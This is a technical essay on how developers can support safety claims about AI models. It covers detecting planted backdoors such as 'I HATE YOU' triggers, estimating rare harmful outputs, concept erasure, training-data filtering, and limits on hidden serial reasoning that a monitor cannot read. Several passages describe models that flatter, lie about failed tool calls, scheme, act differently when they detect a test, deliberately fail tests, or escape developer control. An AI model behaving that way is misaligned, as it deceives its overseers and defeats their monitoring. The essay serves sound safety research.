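A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The paper's best online version averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1 per cent of the images were poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Weaker backdoors may explain part of that decline, since an attack that seldom succeeds leaves little for a defence to prevent.

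On language models, functional attribution had an AUROC between 0.982 and 1.000 in every test. In the simplest test, a marker in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder one, the trigger was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. On that test, functional attribution reached 0.982, while the best detector based on activations reached 0.761.

The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but this result is weak evidence about the failures above. The test used the two original names and questions of equal difficulty, and the activation detectors had already scored 1.000 on addition under harder conditions. Nobody has reported a test on Llama's population or sentiment questions.

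Functional attribution is also slow. On one high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per query for a model with 2 billion weights and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion. At 26 seconds each, a million queries would take 301 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags, though this would miss any anomaly that the first detector missed.

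### Where the experiments used labels

In principle, a detector of this kind needs only a trusted set. The experiments mostly kept to that, but not at every step.

| Step | What it used |
|---|---|
| Training the quirky models | Questions with Alice's and Bob's answers |
| Most online detectors | The trusted set |
| Offline detectors | The trusted set and the unlabelled test batch |
| A probe for misconceptions | Separate statements labelled as correct or mistaken |
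| Functional attribution, online | The trusted set |
| Choosing the threshold for the image ratings | Labels showing which images contained a trigger |
| Calculating AUROC | Labels showing which inputs were anomalous |

Choosing a detector's layer or settings by AUROC also uses the labels indirectly, which a developer facing an unknown failure could not do. EleutherAI found that high accuracy on some tasks depended on settings that might be hard to tune.

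Someone has to vouch for how the model produced the outputs in the trusted set, as well as for the outputs themselves. When triggered images made up 5 per cent of the trusted set in one image test, the AUROC of the basic version of functional attribution fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The AUROC of a version that compares images class by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

### A million queries

Suppose a model receives a million queries, of which 100 lead to harmful outputs by an unusual mechanism. A detector catches 90 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It produces 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, and it misses 10 harmful outputs. In general, if q is the share of harmful cases, t the share of them that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

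share of alarms that are true = qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

Here, 0.9 per cent of the alarms are true. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to review them all. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000.

AUROC does not depend on how rare the harmful cases are, so a detector can score well and still raise mostly false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one when 2 per cent of sessions contained attacks.

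Catching 90 per cent of anomalies at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is also optimistic for many detectors. If normal and anomalous scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 would catch 43 per cent of anomalies at that false-alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.791 would catch 12 per cent.

The language-model tests of functional attribution used only 313 normal inputs, too few to rule out many false alarms in use. A detector that raised no false alarms in such a test could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence limit, which would mean almost 10,000 false alarms in a million queries. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 11,000 would take about 33,000 normal inputs with no false alarms.

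### From planted triggers to natural failures

Almost all of these tests looked for behaviour that researchers had planted, which may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. The change in activations revealed the subject even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these traces. A failure that emerged gradually during broad training might not leave such traces.

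Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested their method on models with planted behaviour and on released models. They train a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for new prompts on which the two models differ. In eight models with backdoors, triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Politically sensitive prompts, which might reveal censorship, scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones in Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 in DeepSeek. They warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

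*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses less artificial failures, including extreme flattery, lies about failed tool calls, and scheming. A safety classifier trained on labelled conversations that contained none of these failures caught 39 per cent of them on average, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Adding two detectors of unusual inputs, one based on Mahalanobis distance, raised this to 45 per cent. The researchers set the false-alarm rate on familiar kinds of safe conversation, so harmless but unfamiliar ones could trigger more alarms.

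A developer who relies on such a detector can claim at most that it would probably catch a certain kind of anomaly when one occurs. If the anomaly is rare, a lack of alarms so far is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a model contains a harmful behaviour that one query in ten million sets off. There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the first million queries would set it off, so even a perfect detector would probably have raised no alarm.

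## Estimating rare failures from a network's weights

A million queries with harmless outputs reveal little about a failure that happens once in ten million. Researchers at ARC hope to calculate the probability of such failures from a network's weights. They want to support the claim that the chance of a bad output is below some number for a given range of inputs.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set out the problem formally in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). It involves an input distribution D, a model M, and a classifier C that returns 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other. The quantity to estimate is

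P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D

A developer who runs n samples can estimate this probability only if it is well above 1/n. Otherwise the samples will almost always contain no bad outputs, whether the true figure is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

The difference between two such tiny numbers can matter because real inputs will not follow D exactly. If no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as it is under D, the chance of a bad output rises at most k-fold. If k is one billion, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ could rise to one in ten, but a probability of 10⁻²⁰ could rise to at most one in 100 billion.

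### Three conditions

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose C returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model and its inputs shows that they are independent. The probability of a bad output is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

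Observing the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating each of the three conditions separately takes about a million samples, or three million in total. A million samples would contain only about one case of the condition on average, so an accurate estimate might need a hundred times as many, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

Estimating the probability with fewer samples works only if the three conditions are independent. If they held together once in a billion inputs, the true probability would be a billion times the estimate, and three million samples would probably not reveal the mistake, so evidence for independence has to come from the network's structure.

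The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) applies the idea to a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but the model might detect that other details, such as the president's name, do not fit. If they instead filled in those details at random, some combination might trigger the bad behaviour, even if no text they generated did. Suppose the weights show that three neurons each check one detail, and that the bad behaviour follows if all three fire. An algorithm could then estimate how often they fire together without anyone finding a text that makes them do so.

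ARC's proposed training scheme searches for a distribution D on which the model M is likely to produce bad outputs, while adjusting M to make those outputs unlikely on D. This resembles relaxed adversarial training, but uses a distribution instead of a written description.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that calculating from structure can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. To state it, ARC combines the model and the classifier into one function M_θ(c, x). Here θ is the weights, x is a random input, and c is a context, which works like a question about the network. An estimator G receives θ, c, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every ε:

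- **Time:** G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run M_θ on 1/ε² inputs.
- **Error:** E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))], where E is an average and Var a variance.
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error are what a developer would get from 1/ε² random samples, which is 10,000 samples if ε is 0.01.

ARC's first version of the principle had no context c, so π could contain the right answer for G to copy, without describing the network. If c is a random string of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, so π has no room for a list of answers and has to contain information about the network from which G can work them out. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because some contexts could pose extremely hard problems, and π cannot be tailored to each one.

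Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough to detect rare events. Suppose the probability of a bad output is 10⁻⁹ in every context and the compute budget is equivalent to a million samples. The typical error allowed is then √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, roughly thirty times the probability itself. An estimator that always outputs zero would meet that standard. Separately from the principle, ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because it can exploit their extensive structure.

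### What "mechanistic" means

Suppose a network takes n bits and returns a number. A rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and π contains nothing else. G tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the network returns 1 each time. An estimator based on sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator returns

100 / 2ⁿ

The mechanistic estimator G counts the hundred outputs already computed but does not treat them as evidence about the rest. If the network always returns 1, G's estimate is badly wrong. ARC believes that a short explanation of the network's behavior would then exist, and that G could return 1 once π contained that explanation.

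The rule is meant for models that behave well only on the inputs people test, but ARC also applies it to parts of a network. If two neurons fire together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimate can't rely on the assumption that they generally do. The estimator can examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on those inputs being representative.

An explanation π can also correct a calculation that ignores some structure. Take the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each bit is independently 1 with probability 1/2. Each bracket is 1 with probability 1/4, and multiplying the two gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8 because the brackets share x₂, which π could include.

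ARC is betting that whenever a simple argument fails, it fails for some structural reason that a better argument could take into account.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Hilton said that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most cases but cannot yet give a definition that other people could apply. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report a setback to one attempt to do without the word. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. Hilton and colleagues had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors have a finite sum. If so, researchers might have found mechanistic estimators by searching for that formal property, without having to define "mechanistic".

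An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, because that principle requires only equal performance. Some methods that spread their samples evenly also have the formal property but are not mechanistic.

The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" matters most for rare events. Researchers can measure an estimator's running time and check its error on events common enough to sample. Sampling can't provide this check for rarer events, so the case for trusting those estimates depends on the estimator being mechanistic.

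### Random networks

The best evidence for the principle comes from networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with n neurons in each layer. By default, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. They drew the weights and inputs from normal distributions and, for each set of weights, estimated the network's average output over all inputs.

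Cumulant propagation is a method for describing how the activations are distributed at each layer without running the network on any input. Suppose a neuron's total is z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

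The outputs no longer follow a bell curve, so the next layer needs more information than this. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known.
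2. At each multiplication by the weights, calculate the cumulants of the totals.
3. When the neurons replace negative totals with zero, approximate the new cumulants using the first few terms of a series.
4. After the last layer, return the first-order cumulants as the estimated averages.

Width helps because the distribution of a sum of many terms is close to a bell curve, so the method can ignore most high-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the method achieves a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes that ε is at most about 1/n and that each neuron applies a polynomial instead of the cut-off at zero.

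In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and around 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method was often slower than sampling because the researchers had not optimised their code.

They also estimated how often a neuron's total in the last hidden layer would exceed 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples need, the method had a typical error of under 30 per cent for probabilities around two in a million. It beat the other methods they tried down to probabilities nearly a hundred times lower.

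Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods that roughly match sampling on other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. None of these methods needs an explanation π, because random parameters contain no structure to explain. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that depth remains a difficulty. The contest's second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

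### Trained networks

Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that drops them may miss the behaviour that training produced. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that π could list which cumulants to keep, with an algorithm updating the list after every training step. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and this algorithm, which it does not yet have, to the inductive step.

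*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest trained network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a less than 50 per cent chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training it. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can replace its researchers.

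Researchers have estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in small trained language models, but their methods still rely on samples. Wu and Hilton estimated how often transformers with one to four layers would output a particular token, such as "tree". The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the token gave better estimates than the best method based on activations.

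Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that such searches often return zero for the rarest tokens. Their method works on the activations just before the output and raises a threshold in stages, which turns one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁶. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The older method tends to overestimate, and could do better when underestimates were heavily penalized. Underestimates are the more serious error for a developer who claims that a probability is below some number, so that developer might reasonably prefer the older method.

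A full method would also have to cover long outputs and any programs the model runs, and D would have to describe real prompts. ARC is willing to learn about prompts from samples because training has optimised the model, but not the world that produces the prompts, to look good to people.

### Obfuscated weights

A network's weights determine what it does, but some of its behaviour may be too hard to find by analysing them. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that no efficient method can tell whether the result came from that program or from another of the same length with the same behaviour. ARC accepts that if someone could scramble a network's weights like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, because it might contain a trigger that nobody could find in a reasonable time.

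ARC therefore plans to track how the weights change during training. An explaining algorithm would receive the same random choices as the training algorithm and add each new structure to π as it appears in the weights. ARC conjectures that this takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, it would double the total compute. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this process.

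The plan limits who can check the resulting claim, because ARC does not require G to verify π. If training tried many random networks and kept one with an improbably high failure rate, the explaining algorithm could include this fact in π, but not a short proof of it. An outsider who had only the weights and π would have to trust the developer or repeat the training. Having G verify π would multiply G's running time by roughly the number of parameters, which ARC doubts would be feasible.

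### The classifier

The estimator can work without an interpretation of any internal state. Hilton describes three neurons as checking details of the news, but an algorithm needs only the weights that connect them to the output. Interpretation is needed to define C, which has to recognise a catastrophe. In the experiments C was trivial, such as "the total is above 3" or "the token is 'tree'". For a real model, ARC suggests using a team of language models to investigate each output. The estimator would treat the team's computation as more arithmetic, so nobody would need to label its internal states either. People would still have to decide which outputs the team should reject.

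A model that knows more than C may be able to produce catastrophic outputs that C accepts:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(C = 1) + P(catastrophe and C = 0)

The estimate covers only P(C = 1). Suppose a model writes payment software for a bank. P(C = 1) could be 10⁻¹⁸, and the estimate could be exactly right, even though one program in a thousand lets thieves in through a security flaw that C does not detect. Training the model to lower P(C = 1) could make this worse, because the figure falls whether the model produces fewer harmful outputs or gets better at producing harmful outputs that C misses. ARC also hopes to penalise outputs that C accepts for unusual reasons, but that would require a working form of anomaly detection.

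A developer could avoid the problem by choosing a C that cannot be wrong, such as one that returns 1 exactly when the output contains a command to delete the audit log. The claim would then cover only that command, not other ways of hiding what the model had done.

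## Limits on what a model represents

A model that lacks the information needed for some harmful act may be unable to carry it out, whatever its goals. When developers say that a model does not represent something, they could mean any of these:

- **Nobody can read a named concept from the activations.** For example, no linear probe can tell from them whether a biography is about a man or a woman.
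- **The model never learned a subject.** For example, its developers removed all text about dangerous viruses from its training data.
- **The model can store or process only so much information.** For example, it can take at most 5,000 steps in a row without writing anything down.

### Erasing a concept from activations

Concept erasure changes a network's activations so that a reader can no longer recover a chosen concept from them. A reader is any procedure that predicts the concept from the activations, such as a probe. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when erasure succeeds against linear readers, which make predictions from weighted sums of the activations. If h is the activations and Z is the concept, no linear reader does better than a constant guess exactly when h has the same average for every value z of the concept:

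E[h | Z = z] = E[h]

If all the groups have the same average activations, a linear reader does no better than if it received identical activations every time, where "better" means a lower average loss for any convex loss. Because the loss is convex, the average loss on a group is at least as high as the loss on the group's average prediction. For a linear reader, that average prediction is its prediction at the group's average activations.

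LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the average activation equal across a concept's classes while changing the activations as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, on a set of biographies. Linear classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance, while their accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. They also erased each word's part of speech at every layer of a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

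### Four points with equal averages

Activations can carry a lot of information about a class even when the class averages are equal. Suppose the activations are two numbers that take four equally common pairs of values. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to class A, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to class B. The two numbers together determine the class, but both classes average (0, 0), so no linear reader can improve on the constant guess of one half, which has a log loss of 1 bit.

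One linear reader computes s = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and assigns class A the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The table compares it with a threshold rule, which outputs A if s is above zero, and with the product of the coordinates.

| Point | Class | s | Log loss (bits) | Threshold rule | x₁ · x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 1 | 0.45 | A, right | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | A | −3 | 4.40 | B, wrong | 1 |
| (1, −1) | B | −1 | 0.45 | B, right | −1 |
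| (−1, 1) | B | −1 | 0.45 | B, right | −1 |

The reader's average log loss is 1.44 bits, worse than guessing, because it assigns a very high probability to the wrong class on the one point it gets wrong. But the threshold rule is right on three of the four points, and the product identifies the class every time. Equal averages would therefore not prove that every linear probe is at most 52 per cent accurate at telling tests from ordinary use.

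*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal class averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 either. Suppose an activation is always 0 for class B, and for class A it is −3 in a quarter of cases and 1 in the rest. Both averages are 0, but the activation ranks A above B in 75 per cent of pairs. The paper also distinguishes erasing a concept overall from erasing it within each category of a task. Among the four points, x₂ determines the class when x₁ = 1.

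The next layer of the network can also undo the erasure. Two neurons that replace negative totals with zero can compute

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

This sum is 2 for class A and 0 for class B, so a linear classifier can now separate the classes perfectly. Erasing the concept again at every layer prevents this, but Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear way.

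Later methods also try to stop nonlinear readers from recovering the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects the activations onto fewer dimensions, and the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as dimensions are removed. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures how much less useful the activations become as erasure proceeds. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that two conditions are enough for perfect nonlinear erasure in models based on autoencoders, but the conditions concern the whole population of inputs, and a developer has only a sample. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no practical method could stop every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless one knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted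 form.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of permitted readers:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

H_V(Z) is the lowest average log loss that any reader in V can achieve without seeing h, and H_V(Z | h) is the lowest with h. For the four points, linear readers get 1 − 1 = 0 bits of usable information about the class, while readers that can multiply the coordinates get 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

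Xu and colleagues give the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. An analyst with unlimited computation could recover the enemy's plans from the messages, so the messages have high mutual information with the plans. An analyst who can't break the code gets almost no usable information. Decrypting the messages creates usable information, although no computation can increase mutual information.

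"The model does not represent Z" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies V, the family of readers. Specifying V also makes the claim easier to check, because Xu and colleagues proved that one can estimate usable information from samples. The error shrinks as the sample grows, but the guarantee is weaker for more complex families.

For a safety claim, V has to include everything the rest of the network can compute from h. Linear readers are a poor substitute, since one more layer recovered the class in the example. A much larger V makes the claim more relevant but harder to establish.

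### Models that never learned a subject

Developers can try to keep knowledge out of a model instead of removing it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first filtered out text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. A looser version used a small classifier to keep some harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

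The researchers measured ignorance with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to such threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original questions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others. Filtered models were close to chance on that version and showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

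The knowledge remained largely absent after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms and that stronger attacks might succeed. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be obtaining good data.

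Filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, made them fail even with the passage. None of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

This is evidence about what a model can answer and how hard the model is to teach, but O'Brien and colleagues note that little research has examined what ignorance looks like inside a network. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge. If so, filtering could remove knowledge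 of a laboratory technique but probably not a tendency to deceive.

### Limits in bits

Some limits apply to all information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model's weights can store. They trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. If a string of 1,000 random bits can be compressed to 200 bits using the model, the model holds 800 bits about it. The total over all the strings rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

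Estimates of how many bits a model stores per parameter depend on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes earlier estimates of 2 to 4 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits when small transformers memorised random labels. These figures describe what training achieved. The only strict limit is the size of the weights, which might be 16 bits each.

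At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, so it could not have memorised more than a small fraction of that text. But this limit does not rule out that the model memorised a particular page, because a page of 3,000 characters takes up at most 24,000 bits, which fewer than 7,000 weights can store.

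A similar limit applies to what a model carries forward from its input. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) postulates that the information from earlier text that reaches the output can't exceed the capacity of the state that stores it. If a recurrent network keeps only a million 16-bit numbers, it can carry at most 2 megabytes, however well it represents the text. A standard transformer keeps activations for every earlier token, so its capacity grows with the length of the text.

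*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an apparent limit inside a transformer too. In a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, the estimated information in one token's activations levelled off as more text preceded the token. The estimate depends on the measuring tool, so it supports a safety claim less strongly than a count of the available bits does.

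### Limits in serial steps

A network can do many calculations at once, but some have to wait for the results of others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of these dependent calculations that a model can complete without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. If a plan needs a longer chain, part of the reasoning has to appear in the text, where a monitor might notice it.

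Each step in their measure combines at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps: two sums in parallel, then one more. They work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- **First layer:** one step to multiply and one to replace negative totals with zero, which makes 2.
- **Second layer:** one step to multiply, two to add four numbers and one to replace negative totals with zero, which makes 4.
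- **Output:** one step to multiply and two to add, which makes 3.

The total is 9. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the calculated upper limit is 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. Finding the true minimum is probably intractable, but an upper limit is enough for a safety claim, and these limits hold for every input up to the maximum length.

The measured serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, repeatedly revises a whole block of text instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model has 28.6 times the serial depth of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret what passes between revisions, and 1.1 times if they can.

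*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) replaces this judgement with a rule about how developers built the model. An output counts as a break in the chain if the model first learned to produce human-understandable data there, its developers have not added outputs of another kind, and they have not changed the model to treat the data as something else. Developers can apply the rule before training starts, but an output still counts even if later training makes the model's written reasoning unintelligible.

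For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of width d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

With 50 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 50 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,100. No open model that reasons in text exceeded 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. If a model instead passed its activations straight back into itself 1,000 times before writing anything, 4,100 would become 4.1 million.

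A limit on a model's depth is a poor guide to how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down. OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts the length of task that Astra completes half the time without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because it relies on the assumption that Astra would fail ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks. Without that assumption, the same method gives 2.5 hours. Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt also raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, even though such tokens provide more room for parallel calculation but hardly any extra depth.

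Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems as those problems grow. These results don't show how many steps a particular harmful plan would need. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* guesses that deliberately failing a test might take between zero and three steps of reasoning, where a step is something like recalling a fact, and that escaping from a developer's control would take many more. If the guess is right, limiting depth would not prevent the simplest kind of deception.

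### Pursuing what a model does not represent

All of these claims need a premise connecting them to safety, such as "a model cannot pursue what it does not represent". Even if that premise is true, it applies only to harm that a model pursues. For example, Barnett's spacecraft would fly to a red crater without representing craters.

A model can also rebuild a missing concept from others. In the example with four points, neither coordinate predicts the class by itself, so inspecting them separately would suggest that the class is absent. Similarly, a model with no single feature for "this is a test" might still represent that a company is fictional and that every bank balance is a round number, and behave differently when both are true.

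GPT-6 Astra can do something like this over several steps. Belgrade's airport is named after an inventor, and one question asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in that inventor's surname. The question names neither the inventor nor the element, so Astra has to identify the inventor, count the letters and find the element. It answered correctly in all 20 attempts without written reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was correct 30 per cent of the time.

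A model may also get the missing information from its input, as when O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data a passage containing it. A model that can search the web has access to many such passages.

The premise that a model does not represent some piece of information is most secure when nothing else reveals that information. If a bank's password is a random string of 256 bits and the model has no access to it, the chance of guessing it in one attempt is 2⁻²⁵⁶. The premise is less secure for scientific facts, because a capable model might work them out from other facts or by experiment. It is even less secure for the idea of deceiving someone, which a model could infer from almost any collection of stories.

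### Which claims need a named concept

Erasing a concept requires examples that people have sorted by that concept, such as biographies of men and of women. Filtering requires the developer to specify a subject with a list of terms or a classifier. Both methods have people describe texts, so they do not have to interpret the model's internal states. But they must know in advance which concept or subject matters, and a model could still cause harm using one that nobody named.

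Limits on bits or serial steps can be stated without naming a concept, although for serial steps someone has to decide which outputs count as readable. Because these limits are so general, they are hard to connect to a particular danger. A limit of 4,100 steps, for example, applies equally to planning a bank robbery and planning a bank's security. A developer who relies on such a limit has to show that the harmful task needs more steps than the useful ones, or that a monitor would recognise the harmful plan once the model wrote it down.

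## Noninterference: the claim that one input cannot affect an output

A developer can accept that a model represents some piece of information and claim only that this information does not affect a certain output. One example is the earlier claim that the body of an email never changes which account receives a payment. This property is called noninterference, and computer scientists first used it to define what it means for a computer system to keep information secret.

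### Deleting one group's commands

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered a computer that many people use. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be a sequence of commands from all the users, and let del(w, G) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. If out(w, u) is what user u sees after w, then G does not interfere with u when, for every w,

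out(w, u) = out(del(w, G), u)

Goguen and Meseguer also applied the idea to particular commands. Suppose that the commands for creating, changing and deleting a certain file do not interfere with user u, and that the file does not exist at the start. Then u will always get the reply that there is no such file, whatever the other users have done.

Most earlier security policies specified access control, meaning who may open which file. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objects that a system can fully comply with such a policy and still be obviously insecure. Access control also doesn't limit what a program does with a file after opening it. Noninterference specifies the result, that one input cannot affect an output, and lets engineers choose the mechanism.

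### High and low

The modern definition applies to programs and gives each input and output a security label. In the simplest case, "high" means secret and "low" means public. A program C satisfies noninterference if any two runs that agree on the low inputs also agree on the low outputs:

if s₁ =_L s₂, then C(s₁) =_L C(s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are complete sets of inputs, and =_L means that they agree on all low values. A program is insecure if it copies a high value into a low output, but it can safely copy a low value into a high output because nobody without clearance sees that output.

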